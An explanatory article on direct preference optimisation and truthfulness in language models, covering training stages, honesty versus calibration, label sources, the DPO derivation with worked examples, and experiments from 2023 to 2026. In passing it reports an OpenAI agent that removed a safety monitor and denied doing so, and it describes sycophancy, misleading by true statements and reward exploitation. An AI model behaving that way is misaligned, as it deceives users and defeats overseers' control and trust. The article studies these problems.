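# Direct preference optimisation and training language models to be truthful

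## What would it mean to train a language model to tell the truth?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible continuation. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. They produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and developers have treated honesty as a training goal since at least 2021. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple training method that other researchers soon applied to the problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers in which a judge has marked one as better. The method has no built-in test for truth, so it makes a model more truthful only when the judge's choices favour true answers. The result therefore depends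 heavily on who the judge is and what the developer means by "truth".

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining. The network processes a very large body of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An optimiser then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by lowering the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The resulting model has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be useful. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in text.

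In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a range of prompts, and training continues on those answers with the same loss. This gets the model to behave like an assistant. But as Rafailov and colleagues point out, it is often easier to get people to compare two answers than to get experts to write one, so developers add a stage built on comparisons. The fine-tuned model generates two answers to one prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. The two answers and the label make up a preference pair.

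Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs in two steps. First, developers fit a reward model, a separate network that scores each answer, so that its scores predict the labellers' choices. Then they train the policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

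Without a constraint, the policy in the second step of RLHF tends to drift towards answers that score highly by exploiting quirks of the reward model but aren't what anybody wanted. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model usually taken from before preference training. The weight of the penalty is written β (beta), and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. DPO keeps the preference pairs, the reference model and β, but replaces both steps of RLHF with a single classification loss.

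### Why imitating text does not reward truth

The capital of Australia is Canberra, but many people think it is Sydney. Suppose that 80 percent of the answers to this question in the training text are Canberra and 20 percent are Sydney. A model that gives the two cities probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of about 0.50 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has an average loss of about 0.93. Pretraining therefore favours the first model, even though it names the wrong city one time in five.

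Real models do somewhat better than this because they also learn which kinds of text tend to contain which answer, so a prompt that resembles an encyclopaedia will draw out fewer popular errors. But the basic problem remains, and Rafailov and colleagues illustrate it with a misconception that half of all people hold. A developer may want the model to know about the misconception, but does not want the model to assert it in half of its answers.

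*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes a second cause of false statements, which would operate even if every sentence in the training data were true. Its example is the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who was born in Paris. A model that almost always produces "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always correct, but its loss is enormous whenever the training text contains any other wording, because the model gave that wording almost no probability. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica, gets a much lower loss. Tian and colleagues call this "smearing". It leads the model to produce some false statements when it generates text, and this is probably worst for facts that the training text barely covers.

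The model may still have the right information. In the Australian example, Canberra has four times the probability of Sydney, so a model that always gave its most probable answer would always get that question right. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models showed systematic signs of uncertainty when they answered simple questions wrongly. This is the main reason for optimism about later training, which may only have to select among things the model already represents. Rafailov and colleagues describe the aim of preference training in the same way. If the model doesn't have the fact at all, training has nothing to select, and the best answer the model can give is that it doesn't know.

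### Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and factual precision

"Telling the truth" can refer to several different targets, and a method that hits one can miss the others.

Truthfulness means asserting what is true and not asserting what is false. To judge it, one compares the answer with the world.

A model is honest if it asserts only what it represents as true and describes its own uncertainty and conduct accurately. Judging honesty therefore requires evidence about the model, which is harder to get than evidence about whether a statement is true. A rough but workable test is to ask the model the same neutrally worded question many times and see which answer it gives most often. Researchers also look for signs of truth and falsehood in the network's internal activity.

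A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of all the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence, 70 percent are correct. The confidence can be a figure the model states in words or one a researcher computes from its outputs.

Factual precision applies to longer answers. It is the share of an answer's checkable claims that evidence supports.

A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". Whether abstention is good behaviour depends on what the model would otherwise have produced.

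The example of Australia's capital is enough to distinguish most of these. The middle column of the table shows the result of asking the model the neutral question many times.

| Answer | What the model gives when asked repeatedly | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "You're right, it's Canberra." | Sydney, nearly every time | True but dishonest |
| "It's Sydney." | Sydney, nearly every time | Honest but false |
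| "Canberra. I'm 99 percent sure." | Canberra, 60 percent of the time | Accurate but overconfident |
| "I don't know." | A different city almost every time | An honest abstention |

The first row is a case of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The answer is true only because the user happened to be right. A grader who checks only the answer will pass it, and training on that check will strengthen a habit that produces "You're right, it's Sydney" when a user believes the capital is Sydney. If the model otherwise always answered "Canberra", the "I don't know" in the last row would misrepresent the information the model has, and would count as dishonest although it asserts nothing false about Australia.

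A model can also mislead without saying anything false. If a user asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model might answer that Sydney is the country's largest city and that the prime minister has an official residence there. Both claims are true, so factual precision is 100 percent, but the user comes away thinking that Sydney is the capital. Anthropic, which develops Claude, counts this as deception in the constitution it has published for its models, which lists technically true statements and selective emphasis among the ways of creating a false impression.

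A model can raise its factual precision by saying less. Suppose an answer claims that Canberra is the capital of Australia, that Walter Burley Griffin won the competition to design it, that parliament moved there in 1927, and that it moved there from Sydney. The last claim is wrong, because parliament had been sitting in Melbourne, so precision is 75 percent. An answer with only the first claim scores 100 percent but gives the user much less information. Tian and colleagues therefore report how many correct and how many incorrect statements a model makes, and call a result a strict improvement only when the number of correct statements rises and the number of incorrect ones falls.

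### How honesty became a training goal

The phrase "helpful, honest, and harmless" made honesty a goal of assistant training. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, chose the three words because they were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what people want from an AI system. They also called the criteria ambiguous and expected the best behaviour to be a compromise between them. Bai and colleagues (2022) kept the formula in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although their title omits honesty. They found that their training made models more honest, but judged that they were "just scratching the surface" of that problem. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment* page still described the purpose of the company's training research in those three words.

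The guidance has become more detailed. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to lie, and distinguished lying by commission (making an intentionally untrue statement) from lying by omission (withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding). It also ruled out white lies. For example, if a user who has cheated on a partner asks whether the partner will forgive them, the model should not assure the user that the partner will.

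However, a developer could override the rule with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company wants to keep secret that its bot, Fred, is built on GPT-4, and the approved reply to a user who asks is that Fred isn't sure. For questions that probe for confidential or hazardous information, OpenAI ranked an outright lie as the second-worst response, better only than disclosing the information.

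Anthropic instead lets a business give Claude another name and personality. Claude may then decline to confirm what it is, but it should never directly deny being Claude. The constitution does not include honesty among its absolute rules, although Anthropic wants it to work almost like one. The honesty norms cover only sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay or a role that the user has asked for does not count as lying. Anthropic uses "truthful" to mean asserting only what Claude believes to be true, which is honesty in the sense defined above. A model could meet that standard perfectly and still make false statements that it believes.

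OpenAI replaced its 2025 Model Spec on 29 October 2026 with a version built around five values, one of which is "honesty and transparency". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with OpenAI still relying on rules of action where Anthropic emphasises character. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the week before, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A fact-checker could not have caught that denial by consulting an encyclopaedia. Much of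 the honesty these companies now ask for concerns the model's own conduct, which experiments that count errors in biographies do not measure.

### Where preference labels come from

To train a model towards any of these principles with DPO or RLHF, a developer has to turn the principle into labels. Each label records which of two answers the judge favoured, but not why. The label is also relative, so if both answers name Sydney, the judge still favours one, perhaps because it is better written. Whether the label tracks truth depends on the judge.

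The original judges were people. An ordinary labeller reads two answers and picks one, often without looking anything up, and may prefer the one that reads well to the one that is accurate. Professional fact-checkers do look things up, but they are expensive. Tian and colleagues cite a study in which a professional took about nine minutes to check one short biography, and annotating 505 of them cost about $2,000. That is roughly $4 per answer, or $8 for each preference pair.

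Another language model can do the judging instead. People write a one-page rubric describing what they want, and the model applies it to as many pairs as the developer can pay to process. Any mistakes the judging model makes end up in the labels.

Automatic fact-checkers are narrower. Tian and colleagues use FactScore, in which one model splits an answer into single claims and a second checks each claim against Wikipedia. They label the answer with the larger share of supported claims as preferred. FactScore comes closest of all the automatic sources to measuring factual precision directly, but it only works where a good reference text exists and the checking model reads it correctly.

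The last source is the model's own confidence. Tian and colleagues turn each claim into a question, have the model answer it 20 times, and group the answers that mean the same thing. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, and the response whose claims have the higher average score wins the comparison. This method needs no reference text, but it depends entirely on the model being calibrated, so that an answer it keeps giving is usually right. If the model is poorly calibrated, the labels are unreliable. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" 19 times out of 20. The claim that Sydney is the capital then scores 0.95. The claim that Canberra is the capital also scores 0.95, because the score depends on the size of the largest group and not on whether the claim belongs to it.

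## How does direct preference optimisation work?

DPO uses preference pairs in the same way regardless of who labels them. Rafailov and colleagues derived the method by rearranging the mathematics of RLHF, so it is easiest to start with RLHF and see which parts DPO removes.

### From choices to rewards

RLHF assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number that is higher for better answers. Nobody can observe this number. Developers only observe choices, so they need a rule that links choices to rewards. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If A and B are two answers to the same prompt, the probability that the judge picks A is

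P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / ( exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)) ) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. The rule treats disagreement among judges as noise, so if 80 percent of them choose A, it gives A a lead of about 1.39.

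To fit a reward model, developers adjust its parameters until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. For a pair in which the judge preferred A, the loss is

reward-model loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

This is the standard loss for binary classification. It is close to zero when the reward model scores A far above B, and large when it scores B far above A.

The second step of RLHF trains the policy to

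maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The average is over prompts and the answers the policy generates for them. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. π_ref(y|x) is the same quantity for the reference model. The average logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is the KL divergence between the two models, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

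Language models generate text by picking discrete tokens, so developers cannot differentiate this objective directly. They use reinforcement learning instead, and in 2023 the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

### The best policy for a given reward

The objective has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO. Take a single prompt. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

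log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β

Since r(x, y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x, y)/β), the two terms merge into one:

log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) )

The expression under π(y|x) is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to 1 over all answers. Its sum over all answers is called the partition function, Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

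π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

We now minimise the KL divergence between π and π_r, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π_r itself. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

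Nobody can use this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of just 100 tokens.

### Removing the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

So for any policy one can write down a reward for which that policy would be optimal. The troublesome term β log Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

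r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log( π_r(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − β log( π_r(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) )

The last step is to put this difference into the reward-model loss, with the policy under training, π, in the place of π_r:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log( π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − β log( π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) )

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. The quantity β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) is the implicit reward of answer y. It is positive if the policy is more likely than the reference model to give that answer, and negative if it is less likely. The expression inside σ is the margin, which is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one.

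The loss for a pair depends on four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each of the two models. It takes about six lines of code. Unlike in RLHF, the policy doesn't generate any text during training.

The substitution doesn't restrict which preferences the method can express. Rafailov and colleagues proved that for any reward function there is exactly one implicit reward that implies the same preferences, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. They also extended the derivation to rankings of more than two answers. These results describe an optimum that a real network trained on a limited set of pairs may not reach.

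### The capital of Australia, with numbers

Suppose the reference model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.3 and "Sydney" with probability 0.6, with the remaining 0.1 spread over other answers. Suppose also that a labeller prefers "Canberra" and that β is 1.

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both ratios are 1, both implicit rewards are 0 and the margin is 0. The modelled preference for Canberra is σ(0) = 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Every pair therefore starts with this loss.

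If training moves the policy's probabilities to 0.5 for Canberra and 0.4 for Sydney, Canberra's implicit reward is log(0.5/0.3) = 0.511 and Sydney's is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.405. The margin is 0.916, the modelled preference is 0.714 and the loss is 0.336.

Suppose that many labellers judge this pair and 80 percent of them choose Canberra. The average loss is then lowest when the modelled preference is also 0.8, which requires a margin of log 4, or 1.386. With β = 1, the policy's odds of Canberra against Sydney must be four times the reference model's odds. The reference odds were 1 to 2, so the fitted odds are 2 to 1, for example probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. The result depends on the reference model as well as the labels. If the reference odds had been 1 to 8, the same labels would give fitted odds of 1 to 2, and the trained model would still produce "Sydney" more often than "Canberra".

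A smaller β weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model, so the same labels move the policy further from it. In general, training on these labels multiplies the reference odds by 4 to the power of 1/β.

| β | Fitted odds of Canberra against Sydney |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 8 to 1 |
| 0.1 | about 524,000 to 1 |

At β = 0.1, a common setting, a four-to-one majority among labellers can make the policy almost certain to give the majority's preferred answer. This helps when the majority is right, but if 80 percent of labellers believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the policy would become almost certain to answer Sydney. The final probability is therefore a poor guide to how confident the labellers were, let alone to how likely the answer is to be true.

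Most real datasets have only one label per pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the amount of training limits how far the policy moves at least as much as β does.

### What a training step changes

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair affects the network. Writing s(x, y) for the implicit reward, the gradient for one pair is

∇ DPO loss = −β σ( s(x, B) − s(x, A) ) × ( ∇ log π(A|x) − ∇ log π(B|x) )

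The optimiser moves the parameters against the gradient, which raises the log-probability of the preferred answer A and lowers that of the rejected answer B. The factor σ( s(x, B) − s(x, A) ) is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to 1 minus the modelled preference for A. If the implicit reward is already much higher for A than for B, the weight is close to 0 and the pair has little effect. If the reward is higher for B, the weight is more than 0.5 and approaches 1 as the gap grows. Classifiers trained with a logarithmic loss generally behave this way, learning most from the examples they get most wrong.

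The table shows four possible states of the policy in the Australian example, again with β = 1 and reference model probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6.

| Canberra | Sydney | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | −1.386 | 1.609 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.336 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.609 | 0.182 | 0.17 |

The weighting matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with unlikelihood training, which also raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones but has no such weight. A model trained this way to summarise forum posts produced long strings of the word "when". A log-probability has no lower limit, so a method that keeps pushing down on rejected answers can ruin the model. DPO's weight shrinks once the pair is in the right order. However, a wrongly labelled pair also gets a large weight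 if the other pairs have taught the policy the right answer, because the implicit reward then disagrees with the label.

"Ranked wrongly" here refers to the change since the reference model. A policy that assigns probability 0.4 to Canberra and 0.5 to Sydney has a positive margin, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, yet the model is still more likely to output "Sydney". A developer who monitors only how many pairs the implicit reward ranks correctly could easily miss this.

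The last row of the table has the lowest loss of the four, although the probability of Canberra has fallen from 0.3 to 0.25. Sydney has fallen much further, and 0.65 of the probability has gone to answers that appear in neither half of the pair, such as Melbourne. The loss does not reflect this because it depends only on the margin. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model for legal and other professional work, describes the same problem, and its remedy is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer. This extra term has a large weight in datasets where the preferred answer is a strict factual target, and a small or zero weight where the pair is about style or helpfulness and many other answers would have been just as good.

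### Pairs, reference model and β in practice

Developers often take the answers in a pair from public datasets or other models instead of the fine-tuned model. In the *Thomson* recipe for general skills, for example, several open models each answer the prompt, and a judging model compares the answers two at a time, using a list of criteria and an existing answer as a reference. The answer that wins the most comparisons becomes the preferred one. The rejected answer is the one from the model being trained if it came third or lower, and otherwise the runner-up. The recipe excludes answers from models in the judge's own family, since the judge may favour them.

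The reference model is normally the fine-tuned model from which DPO starts. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found that two training toolkits, LLaMA-Factory and TRL, freeze a copy of the policy at the start of DPO if the user doesn't name a reference model. If the pairs come from some other model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so that the reference model gives a reasonable probability to the kind of text in the dataset. Because the reference model never changes, its log-probabilities can be computed once for all pairs before training, as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes. This avoids keeping a second model in memory.

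Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also used 0.1 for its first OLMo model, described in *OLMo* (2024). *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched values between 0.01 and 0.3 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Other recipes set β to 5 without constraining the model much more tightly, because they use a length-normalised loss, which divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. For a 50-token answer, β = 5 on the average is equivalent to β = 0.1 on the sum, and for a 500-token answer, to 0.01. These recipes normalise the loss because a sum over tokens tends to be larger for long answers, so length can affect the margin independently of quality. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes Ai2's post-training recipe, compared several versions and found that only length-normalised DPO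 improved on the starting model overall.

Readers also have to check whether a paper reports β or its reciprocal. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's DPO service with β between 0.05 and 2, but reports 1/β, so a larger reported value means stronger pressure from the preferences.

### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. The results made the method popular but are now mainly of historical interest.

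The first task was to continue the opening words of a film review with positive sentiment. The true reward was a sentiment classifier's score, which made it possible to measure exactly how well each method solved the RLHF problem. GPT-2-large wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier's scores were used to form six preference pairs per opening. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence from the reference model. It beat even a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores directly. Both methods have the same objective, so this was evidence that PPO optimised it poorly, at least in that implementation.

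The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with ones that people had written. It preferred DPO's about 61 percent of the time and PPO's 57 percent, with each method at its best sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is). PPO got much worse at high temperatures, but DPO did not. When both models summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training, DPO won 36 percent of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26 percent.

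The DPO paper also compares the two methods directly and checks GPT-4's judgements against people's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54 percent of the time when instructed to look for a precise and concise summary, but only 47 percent when just asked which summary covered the important points better. The wording of the instructions therefore changed which method won. The paper uses the wording under which GPT-4 agreed better with people overall, which seems reasonable, but a lead of a few points under an AI judge is weak evidence.

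For the third task, dialogue, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset, and it did about as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The comparison with PPO was unsatisfactory, because the only PPO model the researchers had was a publicly available one that they couldn't get to outperform the base model.

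None of the three tasks measured truthfulness, and in one published example the evaluation favoured an answer with a factual error. A user asks for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. In the dataset's preferred answer, the assistant asks what the user wants to write about. The DPO model instead gives a short history, which includes the false claim that African Americans were then the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States. GPT-4 chose the DPO answer as more helpful because it gave more detailed information.

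### DPO in open models since 2024

By 2026 DPO had become a standard middle stage of training. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical sequence as supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Tulu 3* used this sequence in 2024, and its successor *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied it to a new family of models. The rewards for reinforcement learning mostly come from checks that a program can run, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

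The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of models for which Ai2 released all the data, code and intermediate versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built most of the preference pairs in *Olmo 3* without a judge. For each prompt, a large model (Qwen3 32B) wrote the preferred answer and a much weaker one (Qwen3 0.6B) wrote the rejected answer. They used 200,000 prompts for the version that reasons at length before answering and 259,922 for the version that answers directly. For the second version, they also added pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

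*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers matters more than how good either one is. In one of its experiments, the preferred answers came from a model that scored 11.4 points lower on average than the model being trained, yet the trained model still improved by 2.1 points.

Ettinger and colleagues found a similar effect. Their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on the large model's answers lowered the average to 64.5, but DPO on the same answers, paired with the weak model's, raised it to 72.9. They suspect that imitating the large model's answers lowered the scores because the model had already trained on better material. DPO could still learn from the difference between the two models' answers.

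They also tested whether DPO is worth keeping when reinforcement learning follows it.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1 |
| DPO | 72.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

The combination did best, although the gaps are small and each figure comes from a single evaluation run. In the Interconnects post *Olmo 3*, the Olmo team calls DPO a "highly iterable, cheap, and stable preference learning method despite its critics".

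The recipe doesn't always work well. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers from one strong model, Qwen3 32B, and one weak model, Qwen3 0.6B. These pairs raised its average score by only 0.17 points, whereas an existing dataset with answers from a mixture of sources raised it by 3.18. Ettinger and colleagues report that more data eventually makes results worse, so they tune the size of the dataset. They also found that large models write longer answers than small ones, which teaches the model being trained to be verbose. For the chat portion of the direct-answer version, they kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

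Later releases have kept the DPO stage. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists one pass over 259,922 pairs with the length-normalised loss and β = 5. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reused 150,000 of the Olmo 3 pairs for a model from the chip company AMD. At first, DPO made the model worse than the fine-tuned version it started from. Instella is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. During DPO, a mechanism that spreads work evenly among the sub-networks was still running and changed the first-choice sub-network for 54 percent of tokens. Switching it off cut this to 5 percent and solved the problem. *Thomson* used two stages of DPO, one for general skills and one for long research tasks, to give reinforcement learning a better starting point.

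These recipes show that DPO is useful for building capable models, but their labels are only indirectly related to truth. In the Olmo 3 pairs, "preferred" usually means that the larger model wrote the answer. Larger models know more, so the preferred answer is probably the more accurate one in most pairs, but nobody checked this. The results on PopQA, a test of factual recall, are somewhat encouraging. DPO raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 20.8 to 24.7, and that of the direct-answer model of the same size from 16.5 to 20.7. Reinforcement learning then lowered the scores to 23.7 and 14.1. However, PopQA counts a response as correct if it contains the right answer, even if it also contains false statements, so a model can score higher without becoming more truthful.

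## Is direct preference optimisation the same as training a reward model?

In theory, direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the same as training a reward model. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score, and under ideal conditions DPO and RLHF end with the same policy. Rafailov and colleagues make this point in their subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Real training doesn't meet the ideal conditions, so the two methods can favour different answers.

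### The equivalence theorem

Preferences never completely determine rewards. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a quantity f(x) that depends on the prompt but not the answer.

Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences, because f(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), for every answer, and the partition function Z(x) by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. Each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one implicit reward, which can be found by subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class.

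Suppose the reference model gives Canberra a probability of 0.3, Sydney 0.6 and one other answer 0.1, and that the rewards are 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, Z is 3.95 and its logarithm is 1.37. Subtracting this from the rewards leaves implicit rewards of 0.63, −0.37 and −1.37, which correspond to a policy with probabilities of 0.56, 0.41 and 0.03. If the rewards had been 12, 11 and 10, log Z would have been 11.37 and the implicit rewards would have been the same.

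The proof assumes that:

- judges choose between answers as the Bradley-Terry model describes (or its extension to rankings, the Plackett-Luce model)
- β is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero
- the policy can be any probability distribution over answers.

Two actual training runs will agree only if there are also enough labels to show how often judges prefer each answer, the comparisons link all the answers to one another, and both optimisers reach their optimum. None of these assumptions is quite true of a real language model, and the one about the policy is the furthest from the truth.

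### When the policy cannot express the reward

A language model has billions of parameters, but there are far more possible answers, so training can't set each answer's probability independently. Making one answer more likely also affects others. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) worked out what DPO does under this restriction.

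Only some reward functions correspond to a policy the network can represent, and the true reward is usually not among them. DPO then finds the representable reward whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, weighting each pair of answers by how often judges compared it. The result therefore depends on which comparisons are in the dataset, even with unlimited labels and a perfect optimiser.

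Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three unnamed answers, which we can call Canberra, Melbourne and Sydney. Their true rewards are 3, 2 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(−θ) for Canberra, exp(θ) for Melbourne and 1 for Sydney, so it can't make Melbourne more likely without making Canberra less likely.

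Now suppose almost all the comparisons are between Melbourne and Sydney. Judges prefer Melbourne 73 percent of the time. With β = 1, DPO matches this rate by setting θ to 1.

| Policy | Canberra | Melbourne | Sydney | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

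DPO made the best answer the least likely one, although most judges were right about each pair. If most comparisons had been between Canberra and Melbourne, DPO would have moved θ in the right direction. RLHF does better because its reward model gives each city a separate score, and the reinforcement learning step uses all three. But the reward model must be accurate about Canberra, which requires at least some labels that involve Canberra.

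The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of every answer in the dataset. These numbers account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. Without a restriction, they could account for all of it and the policy would learn nothing, so a penalty restricts them to combinations that wouldn't change the policy under RLHF. In the city example, Canberra and Melbourne must therefore have the same δ. The true rewards of 3, 2 and 1 then split into δ values of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 and implicit rewards of 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The implicit rewards now favour Canberra whichever pair the judges compared most often.

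Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat answers that an AI model judged, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The model got 25.4 percent right before this training, 27.1 percent after DPO and 39.3 percent after AuxDPO. DPO lowered its score in history from 38.1 to 32.6 percent and in law from 27.3 to 23.6 percent, whereas AuxDPO improved both.

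A gain of 14 points on an exam is surprisingly large for training on chat preferences, and I want to see other groups reproduce it. The theory also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, but developers typically use values around 0.1. The argument that DPO is sensitive to the mix of comparisons seems sound, but it is still unclear how much this harms a large model in practice.

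### How well implicit rewards judge new answers

A reward model is useful only if it also ranks answers it did not see in training. One can test this for both kinds of reward by training them on the same pairs and counting how often each scores the preferred answer higher in new pairs.

Lin, Seto and colleagues ran this comparison with Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024). They trained on UltraFeedback, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, or Arena, and tested each reward on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. On held-out pairs, the implicit reward and the explicit reward model were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52 percent of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90 percent of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy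 fell by 3 percent on average and 7 percent at most.

They then tested whether the gap matters for training. Starting from a Gemma 2B model that had been through DPO, they repeatedly generated new answers, labelled them with one of the two rewards and ran DPO again. The initial DPO model won 10.1 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, after a correction for answer length. Two more rounds raised this to 13.9 percent with the explicit reward model and 11.1 percent with the implicit reward. An implicit reward can therefore be used to label new data, but in this experiment the gain from a separate reward model was nearly four times as large.

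The gap is puzzling because the two kinds of reward can share the same network, data and loss. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traced it to how each reward is computed. An explicit reward model computes a score from the hidden representation of the whole answer, which is the list of numbers the network produces after reading it. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so what the model learns about one carries over to the other. An implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of particular tokens, which makes it much more sensitive to wording.

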